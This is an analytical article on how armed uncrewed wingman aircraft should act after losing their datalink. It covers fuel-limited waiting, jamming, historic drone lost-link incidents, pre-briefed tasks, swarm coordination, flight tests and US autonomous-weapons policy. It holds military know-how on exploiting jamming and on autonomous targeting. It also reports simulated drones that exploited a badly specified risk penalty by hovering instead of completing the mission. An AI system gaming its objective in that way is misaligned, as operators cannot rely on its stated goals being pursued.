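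That works only while the wingman knows roughly where the fighter is. A minute after the last position report, the fighter could be 15 km from that position in any direction, and after ten minutes it could be 150 km away. The longer the wingman holds course before searching, the less likely it is to find the fighter.

If a wingman orbits at an agreed point, the pilot knows where to look for it. The point should be where the link is likely to work, and each wingman needs its own altitude there to avoid collisions. An orbiting aircraft is easy to attack, so the plan may include a second point or limit the time spent at the first.

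Rejoining the formation brings the wingman closest to its pilot, and it is probably the hardest of these manoeuvres to automate. The wingman has to find the fighters with its own sensors, since their position reports have stopped. If it switches on a radar, it may break the emission control that caused the silence. The fighter pilots see an approaching jet that doesn't answer, and they may mistake it for an enemy. An agreed direction, height and speed of approach would reduce that risk.

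A wingman that returns to base has to navigate there, land without a pilot's help and clear the runway for other aircraft. It may also have to divert if a missile has hit the runway, but that news would normally arrive over the link it has lost. A short-range radio at the base could send the warning, but by the time the wingman is close enough to receive it, another runway may be out of reach. The plan should therefore set a decision point on the way home, beyond which the aircraft won't have enough fuel to go anywhere else.

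Ending the flight is the last resort. The FAA's notice defines "flight termination" as deliberately ending a flight after an unrecoverable lost link, a loss of control or another failure that makes the flight unsafe. The aim in peacetime is to keep the aircraft away from people, and in war the operator must also consider who will recover the wreckage. Loss of signal alone should not trigger termination, because a mistake would destroy the aircraft.

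A lost link can cause trouble even after it returns. A U.S. Air Force accident report describes an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, that lost the signal carrying its pilot's commands just as it touched down. The aircraft automatically began a go-around, aborting the landing to climb away. The pilot failed to carry out the go-around procedure, and the sensor operator failed to check the throttle and pitch settings. The Reaper stalled, the pilot made the stall worse by over-controlling it, and it hit the runway. The investigator blamed both the loss of the link and the crew's errors. A pilot commanding a wingman won't handle its throttle, but does need to know what state the aircraft is in before sending it a new order.

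### Return or reconnect?

According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force preparing for ‘tethered’ and ‘untethered’ CCA drone operations*, Major General Evan Dertien, then commander of the Air Force Test Center, asked an audience in early 2023 what the autonomy should do if a tethered aircraft unexpectedly lost communications: return to base automatically or "posture itself to reestablish the connection". He didn't say which he preferred. The Air Force was about a year away from awarding its CCA development contracts and still taking "baby steps", with safety as the first priority and capability to follow.

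Dertien was responsible for test flights over the United States, where returning to base is easy to justify. Other officials at the same event were talking about combat. Major General Scott Jobe of Air Combat Command expected jamming to cut off the human operator at times, and said that the Air Force had prepared for this through mission planning, rules of engagement and autonomy so that the aircraft could "still be effective in the fight". An aircraft returning to base would contribute little to that fight. Major General Heather Pringle of the Air Force Research Laboratory wanted the software's behavior after a loss of communications to be "predictive", apparently meaning that users should know in advance what it would do.

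In September 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told reporters that armed CCAs had to be under tight control, which for him included line-of-sight communications. Breaking Defense's *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (2024) quotes him as saying that "the default, if they lose communications, would be for them to return to base". He added that this takes them out of the fight, which the Air Force didn't want.

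This is the clearest official statement on the subject, but Kendall didn't say how long a CCA would wait before it turned for home, or whether it would first try to reconnect. Because returning is only the default, a mission planner might be able to replace it with another instruction, such as continuing a pre-briefed task. Jobe's remarks fit that reading. Kendall did rule out aircraft "going out and doing engagements uncontrolled".

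The statement is also two years old, and the Air Force appears not to have repeated it for the production aircraft or withdrawn it. Kendall wanted line-of-sight links, but the Air Force has since tested links that reach further. Commands in the May 2026 F-35 test went through a satellite, and Defense News (2026) reports that a YFQ-44A completed a beyond-line-of-sight strike on a simulated target. Kendall, by then out of office, said at a discussion in July that operators would have to build trust in such aircraft through simulations and field experience. Repeated practice with lost links in a simulator will give pilots a better idea of where to find a wingman that has lost its link.

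### How long a wingman can wait

Fuel sets a limit on waiting that no software can change. Suppose a wingman has 70 minutes of fuel when it declares the link lost. It is 40 minutes from base and has to land with 15 minutes of fuel in reserve. The flight home and the reserve together take up 55 minutes, so the wingman can orbit where it is for 15 minutes:

waiting time = fuel remaining − time to base − reserve

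If the aircraft flies directly away from base to look for its pilot, each minute outward adds a minute to the journey home, so it has to turn round after 7.5 minutes. It then has 62.5 minutes of fuel and is 47.5 minutes from base, which leaves the 15-minute reserve. It can search for longer if it flies at right angles to the way home, because the distance to base grows slowly at first.

| What the wingman does | Time before it must head for a runway |
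|---|---|
| Orbits in place | 15 minutes |
| Flies directly away from base | 7.5 minutes |
| Flies at right angles to the way home | 13 minutes |
| Orbits, with a headwind on the way home that cuts its speed by 10% | 10.6 minutes |
| Orbits, with another usable base 25 minutes away | 30 minutes |

These figures assume that the wingman burns fuel at a constant rate, but a jet can usually save fuel by orbiting slowly, and burns more when it climbs to look for a signal. A fixed 15-minute timer would be dangerous in a headwind, so the onboard computer would have to keep recalculating the return level from the fuel left, the wind and the distance to each usable runway.

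Waiting until the last moment has another drawback. A wingman that has used its full 15 minutes has no spare fuel on the way home. If the pilot reconnects with it ten minutes later, they can ask what it saw but can't send it back to the fight. A wingman that leaves after five minutes still has ten minutes of spare fuel, but turning back uses this up quickly because it has to fly the same stretch out and home again. If it turns back five minutes into the trip home, returning to where it started will use all ten minutes.

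Flying towards base can also help restore the link, because base usually lies away from the enemy and the route often takes the wingman farther from the jammer. In the earlier example, a jammer overpowered the 20 km link to the fighter from 100 km away but not from 200 km. A wingman could cover that extra 100 km in under seven minutes. If the fighter, or another aircraft with authority to take over, stays within 20 km of the wingman, the link should come back long before the wingman reaches the runway. A short retreat like this combines both of Dertien's options and uses no more fuel than the flight home would have used anyway.

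### Why going home can be dangerous

The civil routines work because everybody knows what the aircraft will do. In war, only the wingman's own side must be able to predict this. If a wingman broadcast code 7400 openly, for example, an enemy would learn where the aircraft is and that the jamming has worked.

The route home creates a similar conflict. If wingmen always fly the same route at the same height after losing their links, an enemy who has watched a few of them can place a fighter or a missile battery along it. Planners can change the route every day or load several at once, but they have to tell the air-defence crews who will see an unannounced jet approaching, and some of those crews may be jammed too.

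Air-defence crews have shot down friendly aircraft in easier conditions. Military Embedded Systems reports that American Patriot batteries destroyed coalition aircraft by mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait with two men aboard. Military aircraft normally carry equipment that answers a coded radio challenge to show that they are friendly. A returning wingman needs that equipment switched on and loaded with the current codes. If the plan keeps it off under emission control, the wingman has to turn it back on before it comes within range of friendly missiles, but not so early that the enemy can track it by its replies.

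A wingman returning to base can also lead the enemy there. If an enemy radar or satellite tracks the aircraft home, the enemy learns which runway is in use, and other wingmen may be parked there in the open. A detour through an area that the enemy can't observe would help hide the destination. In the fuel example, a ten-minute detour would use up two-thirds of the waiting time.

A wingman that waits or returns to base leaves a gap in the formation. It may have been carrying missiles that the fighters were counting on, or flying ahead with its radar on so that they could keep theirs off. The pilots may not know that it has gone, because they hear nothing from it whether it is waiting, returning or shot down. If they have briefed the timings, they can estimate what it is doing. After 20 minutes without contact, the wingman in the example has either been flying home for five minutes or been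 destroyed.

This gives an enemy a reason to jam the link even when it has no chance of shooting the wingman down. In the fuel example, the aircraft leaves after 15 minutes of jamming. It then needs 40 minutes to reach base, perhaps an hour on the ground for fuel and checks, and another 40 minutes to come back, so it is away for well over two hours. Kendall said in 2024 that the Air Force had planned for one fighter to control roughly three to five CCAs and was now discussing larger numbers. If the CCAs all use the same link and carry the same plan, one jammer could send the whole group home.

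A jammer that transmits for 15 minutes is easy to locate and therefore to attack, and the fighter pilot can restore the link by flying closer to the wingmen. Planners can also give each wingman a different waiting time, so that they leave gradually. But as long as wingmen return to base by default, an enemy knows that jamming for long enough will send them home. This is the best military argument for letting a wingman continue its task alone.

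### When the aircraft does not follow the plan

These arguments assume that an aircraft which has lost its link will do what its programmers intended. That has not always happened.

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its program should have sent it straight back to the airfield, but a Navy spokesman said that "did not happen as planned", according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the helicopter flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington and came within about 40 miles of the city. It took roughly half an hour to regain control, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the military nearly sent fighters to intercept it. The operator regained control by switching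 to another ground control station, according to FlightGlobal. The Navy found a software anomaly.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the crew of an armed MQ-9 lost positive control of it during a combat mission on 13 September 2009. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, and a crewed aircraft brought it down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* adds details from leaked Pentagon documents. Controllers had lost contact with the Reaper, and repeated attempts to recover it failed as it headed for Tajikistan. An F-15E knocked out the Reaper's engine with a Sidewinder missile. At the last minute the controller regained the link and steered the drone into a mountainside. Neither account explains why it was still flying towards the border.

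Some aircraft never return after losing the link. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes an MQ-1B Predator, an armed drone, whose crew lost the link on 4 September 2017, about a minute after taking over from the previous crew. The Predator should have flown an emergency route that its pilot had entered beforehand. Radar controllers and a nearby fighter searched along the route but could not identify the aircraft with certainty. The investigation closed almost a year later without establishing why the link failed, and nobody had found the wreckage by then. Another Predator lost contact in April 2009 while carrying a Hellfire missile. Searchers found its wreckage the next day, downwind of its last reported position, according to Air Combat Command.

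These cases show that a single fault can disable both the link and the backup plan. Designers can reduce that risk by running the lost-link routine on equipment separate from the radio and the main mission software. The cases can't show how often return routines fail, because a drone that loses its link and lands normally rarely appears in news stories or accident reports.

Lists of lost-link incidents often include Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 drone in December 2011. Iran claimed to have taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials spoke of a malfunction. Neither side has published evidence that settles what part the datalink played.

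### The Okhotnik over Ukraine

The case closest to a combat wingman is Russia's Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter"), a stealthy uncrewed jet of about 20 tonnes that first flew in August 2019. Russia designed it to work with the crewed Su-57 fighter. According to Jennings's report for Janes, *Ukraine conflict*, it is meant to fly ahead and send what its sensors detect back to the Su-57's pilot.

On 5 October 2024, an S-70 was shot down near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine, about 20 km from the front line, and fell in territory held by Ukrainian troops. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that people on the ground saw two vapour trails high overhead. The lower trail split in two, and a new object accelerated towards the other trail and met it in an orange flash. At first it was unclear whether a Russian or a Ukrainian pilot had shot down a Russian jet, but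 the debris showed that the aircraft was an S-70.

The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) notes that within hours most sources agreed the attacker was an Su-57 accompanying the drone, but Jennings found that the aircraft could not be positively identified from the footage. It was very likely a Russian fighter of some kind, since Russian channels close to the military discussed the shootdown as their own side's decision.

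The pilot's reason for firing is less certain. Unnamed Russian defence officials told Russian news channels that the S-70 had malfunctioned on a test and evaluation flight and that the escorting aircraft shot it down for safety reasons. Photographs of the wreckage show what looks like the nose of a glide bomb, which led Jennings to conclude that the drone was on a combat mission instead. But a test flight over a war zone could also carry live bombs, and the BBC thought this might have been one of the first attempts to try the aircraft in combat conditions. The drone could have malfunctioned on either kind of flight.

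Analysts cited by the BBC think the Russians most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. In this account, the Su-57 may have flown close to restore contact, and when that failed, its pilot fired to keep the S-70 out of Ukrainian hands. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels also reported a loss of control, but The Aviationist could not verify their claims. Neither government had confirmed any explanation when these reports appeared.

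Jamming is therefore an inference, and "loss of control" could also describe other failures. The S-70's radio may have stopped working, its software may have failed to act on orders it received, or false satellite signals may have given it the wrong position. The short distance between the two jets is also some evidence against jamming, though weak. By the formula given earlier, a tenfold reduction in the distance between two aircraft makes jamming a hundred times weaker relative to their signal. If the Su-57 could command the drone directly, flying alongside it should have overcome all but very powerful jamming. But the fighter may have been relaying signals from a ground base, as the Ukrainian aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi suggested to the BBC. Jamming the longer link from the ground to the fighter would then have cut off both aircraft from the base.

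The BBC reports that the S-70 and the Su-57 were both heading into an area covered by Ukrainian air defences. A drone with a working return routine should have turned back towards Russian-held territory once it had declared the link lost. Perhaps the S-70 had no such routine, or a fault disabled it. It may also have been holding its course, as the civil procedures recommend, when the Su-57's pilot could wait no longer and shot it down. None of these accounts describes how the S-70 was programmed to respond to a lost link.

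## Continuing tasks without the pilot

The enemy has much less reason to jam a wingman that carries on with its pre-briefed task. Jamming still stops the pilot from changing the task, but the enemy has to find the aircraft and shoot it down to remove it from the battle.

Commanders can also leave a wingman in danger more easily than a crewed fighter. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), a paper from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, describes a hypothetical war over the Baltic states in which uncrewed aircraft help crewed fighters break through the Russian air defences around Kaliningrad by finding, jamming and attacking radars. The defenders shoot down many of the uncrewed aircraft at first, but the crewed aircraft survive for later missions. Such defences would presumably include heavy jamming, and wingmen that turned back when it started would leave the fighters to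 attack without them.

### What the Air Force planned

Major General Scott Jobe gave perhaps the fullest public account of the US approach in early 2023. According to DefenseScoop, the Air Force's concepts put a human in or on the loop when the link allows it, and otherwise rely on mission planning, rules of engagement and autonomy.

Mission planning, rules of engagement and autonomy software depend on each other. Suppose a wingman on patrol detects an unknown aircraft after losing its link. Mission planning has set the patrol area, the rules of engagement determine how the wingman may respond, and the autonomy software flies the interception. Without a rule for unknown aircraft, even a wingman with good software would either ignore the aircraft or choose a response arbitrarily.

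Brigadier General Dale White, who oversaw the CCA purchase, said at the same event that the flexibility had to come from mission planning and that the aircraft's design must not restrict it. His statement is consistent with the idea that planners could replace the default return to base on some flights.

Jobe was describing concepts and requirements, and he did not mention a test. A few months earlier, in The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*, he had rated the software for automatic take-off and landing, route and fuel planning, and keeping formation as fairly mature. None of these tasks requires a judgement about an enemy. He also ruled out letting "this robot go out and just start shooting things".

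The software has improved since then. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI-flown mock dogfights as routine in September 2026, but only within visual range. Combat beyond visual range was still the next step, and a wingman patrolling ahead of its fighters would probably first meet an enemy at that distance.

### What a pre-briefed task contains

Fighter pilots call their agreed plan for a failed radio a "contract". Penney (2022), a former F-16 pilot, argues in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* that CCAs need contracts too. She explains that the mission objective, the rules of engagement, any special instructions and the briefing together limit what a pilot out of contact may do. On an agreed cue, the formation can also switch to a second plan that relies on precise timing instead of messages.

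The US Navy has described what a plan for an autonomous aircraft contains but has not published a completed one. According to AVweb's *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (2026), planners set each aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Selected by U.S. Navy PMA-281 for Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning* (2026) also lists settings for the rules of engagement and "AI decision thresholds". The company doesn't define these thresholds, but one might be how certain the software must be before it treats a track as hostile.

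The table fills in such a plan for an invented patrol.

| Part of the task | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Detect aircraft crossing a given line and record their tracks | The wingman flies the pattern but looks the wrong way |
| Area | A box 60 km by 30 km, between 8,000 and 11,000 metres | It follows a track into a friendly missile zone |
| Time limit | Leave at 14:20 | It stays after the fighters have gone home |
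| Permitted manoeuvres | Turn and climb to keep a track, but stay west of the line | It crosses a border |
| Permitted emissions | Passive sensors only, with the radar off | It reveals its position |
| Priority against survival | Leave the area if a missile approaches, then come back | It flees too early or stays too long |
| End conditions | Low fuel, a failed sensor or an unreliable position | It continues when it can no longer do the job |

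A clock time such as 14:20 is a better deadline for the wingman to leave than "40 minutes after losing the link", because on a one-way link the two aircraft may register the failure at different times. With a clock time, the pilot at least knows when the wingman should leave.

The time limit also reduces the wingman's chance of being shot down. If that chance is 10% in each ten minutes of patrol, it is about 34% over 40 minutes. A pilot in contact could end the patrol early when the danger rises, but a wingman on its own needs a rule for doing so.

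A rule for weighing progress against risk is hard to write. In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) trained a simulated group of drones with a score that rewarded progress and penalised risk. At first the penalty applied anywhere an enemy radar could detect the drones, and they learned to hover at a safe distance indefinitely. They began to complete the mission only after Jiang limited the penalty to the range at which the enemy could shoot them down, told them where their objective was and rewarded partial progress.

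Software can also give too little weight to survival. Penney describes simulations by an unnamed defence company in which a swarm flew to the target bunched together, losing aircraft on the outside to protect those in the middle. The swarm achieved the stated goal. A commander might accept such losses among cheap decoys but not among aircraft that cost roughly $30 million each, so the plan has to specify how many aircraft can be lost to achieve the goal.

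The information a task depends on can become outdated before the task ends. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) describes a small drone that lands on a mothership. During a short gap in communications, the drone predicts the mothership's movement, but if it goes too long without fresh data, it aborts the landing and keeps flying. A wingman could also limit how long it relies on old information. For example, its patrol might last until 14:20, but its permission to use a corridor past a missile battery might lapse ten minutes after the last report of the battery's position.

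### Which tasks depend most on the link

A wingman without a datalink is suited to tasks whose instructions stay correct for a long time. No public source ranks CCA tasks this way. The table lists them from least to most dependent on the link, judging by what the wingman would need to know for each.

| Task | What the wingman needs to know | What goes wrong as this gets old |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy flight | The timing and route of the attack it supports | It alerts the defences too early or in the wrong place |
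| Patrol | Which aircraft are friendly | It mistakes a diverted friendly aircraft for an intruder |
| Sensing with delayed reporting | What the pilot wants to find | Its report shows where a target used to be |
| Jamming enemy radars | Where the radars are and whom to protect | It jams in the wrong direction or disrupts friendly radars |
| Escort | Where the protected aircraft is | It guards the wrong piece of sky |
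| Carrying weapons for another shooter | The target's position and whether to fire | The order never arrives, or the target has moved |

A decoy draws enemy radars and fighters away from the real attackers. It can fly a timed route without a datalink. But if the attack is running ten minutes late, jets flying at 250 metres per second are 150 km behind schedule, and the decoy alerts the defenders without helping the attack. A change of route can be worse. *Collaborative Threat-Aware Autonomy (CTAA)* (2026) models a team with a primary aircraft, an escort and a decoy, in which the area each enemy fighter threatens depends on its heading. A decoy that keeps to its old route might turn those fighters towards the aircraft it should protect.

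On patrol, the wingman can keep watching the same area for intruders with its own sensors. Even without permission to fire, it may deter an enemy who doesn't know about that restriction. But its list of friendly aircraft goes out of date, so it won't include, for example, an F-35 that diverts through the patrol area after an engine problem.

The wingman can keep collecting sensor data without the datalink, but some findings lose value while they wait to be reported. A picture of a bridge is just as useful an hour later. A ship moving at 30 knots could be about 9 km away after ten minutes, anywhere in a circle of about 250 square kilometres, and after 20 minutes the circle is four times as large. For a jet, the circle after ten minutes covers about 70,000 square kilometres. The plan could therefore list findings that justify leaving the area to report them, such as a missile battery on the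 fighters' route.

Jamming noise works best when it reaches the radar from the direction where the radar is looking for the attackers. If the attackers are 100 km from the radar and move 10 km sideways to avoid a threat, they will be almost six degrees off the jammer's line, which is outside the main beam of many radars. The radar may also move, change frequency or switch off. The wingman's transmissions reveal its position and may drown out its own receiver, but it can listen for new orders if it stops jamming for 20 seconds every five minutes. The War Zone reports that a human may also have to approve some kinds of non-explosive attack. If so, that approval would have to come before the link fails.

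An escort needs the fighter's current position. If its sensors can detect the fighter, it can continue for a while. Otherwise it can follow the fighter's planned route, but a pilot under attack will leave that route just when the escort is needed.

The hardest task to do alone is the last one in the table, in which another aircraft finds the target and the wingman carries the missile. Without the link, the wingman can't receive an order to fire, and its last track of a jet may be off by 15 km after a minute. It can still take its missiles to an agreed place where the link is likely to return. The rules for weapons determine whether it could ever fire them under an earlier order.

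### Wingmen that can still reach each other

Jamming that cuts off the pilot may leave the links between wingmen intact. In the earlier example, jamming broke a 40 km link to the fighter. Two wingmen 5 km apart with the same radios would have a jamming-to-signal ratio of about 0.3, far below the limit of 10. They could share sensor data and divide the work, although each message would give the enemy another chance to locate them.

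One way for wingmen to divide tasks is by auction. Each wingman scores a task by the fuel, time and risk it would involve, and broadcasts the score as its bid. The wingman with the lowest score takes the task, and the others move on to the next. If a bid gets lost, two wingmen may both assign themselves the task and fly to the same place.

*CC-OPI* (2026) measures the effect of such conflicts in a simulated drone group that uses its own method of sharing tasks. When half the messages between drones failed at random, the group still did about as well overall, but its wasted travel rose by 7.5 km, or about 17%. Drones with conflicting plans often had to meet before they could resolve the conflict. A wingman near its fuel limit may not have enough fuel for the detour.

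Old messages can also cause problems on a link that still works. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) examines when the information civil drones exchange becomes too old for coordination, a condition it calls a "stale-belief regime". It measures how many neighbours receive each message and how often messages miss their deadline, because a good link between two aircraft doesn't show that the whole group is up to date.

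### When the group splits

Suppose four wingmen are searching four sectors when a mountain blocks communication between one pair and the other. Neither pair can detect whether the other has been shot down or is only out of contact. If each treats the other as lost, both spread out over all four sectors. They duplicate each other's work and may collide, because neither has the other's position. If each keeps to its own sectors and one pair has been shot down, half the area goes unsearched.

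Separate altitudes prevent the collision. Each pair could also search only its own sectors for ten minutes, then add only the most important of the missing pair's sectors. That limits duplicated work if both pairs have survived.

If the group has a leader, the next wingman on a list can take over when the leader disappears. But if the group splits, each part may have its own leader giving different orders. Engineers who run computer networks call this "split brain" and often prevent it by letting only a group with more than half the members make changes. This rule works badly in combat. If four wingmen split into two pairs, neither pair has a majority, and if an enemy shoots down three out of five, the two survivors can never form one.

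Penney warns that a CCA whose picture of the situation differs from its human team's may work against them, confuse other aircraft or do nothing. F-22 and F-35 pilots can check which sensor supplied a piece of information and remove that information if they distrust it. Nobody can do this for a wingman that is out of contact, so it needs its own rules for handling doubtful information.

Merging the two pictures is also harder than keeping the newest report. If the two halves recorded the same enemy aircraft in slightly different positions, the combined picture may show two aircraft. A report can also return to the aircraft that made it. For example, wingman A may send a weak track to B, which passes it to C, which sends it back to A. A may then treat it as confirmation from a second sensor. To prevent this, each report has to identify the aircraft that first made it.

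If a group of wingmen splits up, one half may regain contact with the pilot and receive a new task. When the group reunites, that half can pass on the order with the pilot's authentication, the order number and the time of issue, so that the other half can check it.

### DARPA's tests without communications

DARPA tried group autonomy in flight in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme, now complete. DARPA wanted one person to supervise several aircraft. According to DARPA's *CODE*, the aircraft would recommend actions, and the supervisor would approve or refuse them.

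The early flights took place at China Lake, California, where the software controlled the direction, altitude, speed and sensors of RQ-23 Tigersharks, which are small propeller drones (DARPA, 2018). In a harder three-week series at Yuma, Arizona, up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones worked together, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). A human commander gave the drones objectives at the start. The drones then searched for planned and unexpected targets and made simulated attacks on them, against simulated air defences. For long periods they had neither communications with the commander nor satellite navigation.

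The final demonstration was in February 2019, again at Yuma, with six Tigersharks and up to 14 simulated aircraft. DARPA (2019) says the aircraft achieved their objectives even with communications offline. Earlier drones that lost contact with their operator went back to the last mission programmed into them, whereas the CODE aircraft could share information and respond together to a new threat.

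These flights tested the loss of the human link, but they provide limited evidence. DARPA doesn't say how many failures occurred, how many targets the drones found, or how many of the four demonstration runs had communications switched off. UPI writes that the commander directed the drones until communications "were deemed degraded or cut off", which may mean that the testers declared the link lost instead of jamming it. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. The testers scaled down the simulated threats to match, but they didn't fly the software at jet speed.

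### The Navy's demonstrations

The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) was due to take over CODE's software in 2019, and has since demonstrated newer software on faster aircraft. On 11 December 2025, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two BQM-177A jet-powered target drones over the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* reports that the drones received orders from a simulated F/A-18 fighter to defend patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft approached, the drones responded as their task required.

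This is close to the patrol in the table above, and a Navy official said the aircraft flew beyond the visual range of their remote-control operator. But they could still have had a link at that distance, and NAVAIR doesn't report cutting the link to the operator or to the simulated fighter. The test therefore shows that the aircraft could carry out a patrol task, but not that they could do so after losing the link.

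On 10 September 2026, the Navy sent a mission plan to an MQ-20 during an exercise called Gray Flag. Ceder (2026) writes that the aircraft then carried out the plan's instructions on what to do and when. *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), a General Atomics press release in Seapower Magazine, adds that the plan included objectives, constraints and threat information. The company's TacACE software changed the plan as the simulated battle developed.

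A plan that the aircraft can read and adapt is what a wingman needs when it loses contact with its pilot, but none of the accounts mentions a lost link. Ceder says that Hivemind lets drones fly when communications with the pilot are compromised, but Hivemind flew the Navy's BQM-177A, while the MQ-20 used TacACE. General Atomics had also planned to give the MQ-20 three links, including Starlink satellites, so the design was meant to keep the aircraft connected.

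| Test | Aircraft | Loss of the link to the human |
|---|---|---|
| CODE at Yuma, reported in November 2018 | Up to 6 real and 24 simulated | Tested, according to DARPA |
| CODE final demonstration, February 2019 | 6 real and up to 14 simulated | Tested, according to DARPA, but without detailed results |
| Navy patrol test, December 2025 | 2 real BQM-177As with a simulated fighter | No test reported |
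| Navy mission plan, September 2026 | 1 real MQ-20 with simulated aircraft | No test reported; Ceder mentions it only as a capability of Hivemind |

### Simulated teams with broken links

*Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025) simulates a team of interceptors chasing a target while the links between them lose up to 80% of their messages. With conventional pursuit, the success rate fell to 45–50% under moderate loss. The paper's method, in which the interceptors hunt as a pack, did better, but both methods got much worse once the links lost more than 60% of messages.

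The paper describes the pack method as resistant to communication loss, but reports that it leads by 20–25 percentage points at every level of loss. If the lead is about the same with perfect communications, the pack method is better at catching targets in general and loses roughly as much performance as the other method when messages fail.

A team's own sensors can make up for some lost messages. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), four simulated robots tried to reach their goals without colliding. Their success declined gradually as more messages were lost, based on 50 runs at each level of loss. In an example with 95% of messages missing, only one robot finished. The researchers deliberately limited what each robot could see, so a wingman with good sensors might cope better.

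Coordination matters in air combat too. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) compares training methods in two-against-two combat beyond visual range. The most coordinated method reached a win rate of 87%, well ahead of aircraft that learned independently. Because the aircraft were trained differently, the result gives only a rough idea of how much worse a trained pair would fight if its link failed.

Jiang's simulation sends 25 drones across a map defended by missile sites, interceptors and jammers. A run succeeds if at least 30% of the original drones are at the objective at the same time. Jiang randomly cut up to 75% of the links between drones and repeated the main comparison with new training runs.

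| How the drones decide | Success with no random link loss | Success with 75% link loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed rules | 100% | 100% |
| Training with working links | 27% | 35% |
| Training with links that often fail | 35% | 62% |
| Training with working links, repeated | 36% | 44% |
| Training with links that often fail, repeated | 71% | 89% |

The trained drones did better with fewer links. Jiang suggests, as a plausible explanation, that training with unreliable links made each drone more decisive and less dependent on the others. The results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points in the first comparison.

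The fixed rules steer each drone towards a known objective and away from threats and neighbours. They succeeded every time, though with heavier losses, which shows how little communication this mission needs. An escort mission, in which the objective moves, could give a very different result. Jiang's software also receives the current rate of random link loss, which a real wingman would have to estimate.

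Jiang also tried to let a commander change the drones' priorities without retraining them. 81% of the drones survived whether the priority was survival or speed, and no run succeeded under any of the four settings. Jiang blames the short training, but the result shows that software may not follow a priority just because the plan contains one.

All four simulations of broken links interrupt messages between machines, while a wingman's main problem is losing the person who gives it orders. Random losses also don't represent a long outage well. If an aircraft sends one message a second and 75% of them fail at random, one still gets through every four seconds on average. The chance that all the messages in the next minute will fail is about one in 31 million, but a jammer that stays on for that minute can block them all every time. Jiang's simulated jammers block all links within their range,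 and CC-OPI also tests bursts of losses, but neither tests a team that loses its commander for 15 minutes.

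## Weapons after the link is lost

A wingman that has lost its link may still carry missiles, sensors that can find a target, and software that can fly the aircraft into range. Whether it can fire depends on rules as much as on technology. For US forces, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether a human must select the target. In a semi-autonomous weapon system, a human operator selects every target or specific group of targets. Software may still find and track possible targets, decide which selected target to attack first, time the shot and guide the missile. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A wingman that fires only at aircraft its pilot has selected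 is semi-autonomous, but it becomes an autonomous weapon system if its software can make the selection.

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every attack. Some people, including officers, believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said so in 2021, and calls him "simply wrong". The directive generally allows autonomous weapons if three senior officials approve them before formal development and again before they enter service. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The rule described earlier, that a pilot must authorise any attack by a CCA,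 is therefore stricter than the directive's general requirements.

### The sentence that disappeared

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications were degraded or lost, the weapon must not select and attack any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A wingman could still attack an aircraft that its pilot had selected before the link failed.

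The 2023 text no longer contains that sentence. It was cut from the policy section and does not appear in the sections on responsibilities, testing and review, or in the glossary. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, compares the two versions paragraph by paragraph for the think tank CNAS but does not mention the omission. He led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, so he knew the old text well. But he wrote that he would comment only on the most significant changes, and he may not have counted this as one. Horowitz called the whole revision "not a major policy change".

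There is a good argument for that view. By definition, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. A wingman whose software begins selecting targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no such mode. An aircraft that behaved in the way the old sentence ruled out would therefore need review by the three officials. The 2012 text did not ban that behaviour absolutely either, because it let senior officials approve weapons outside its standard categories.

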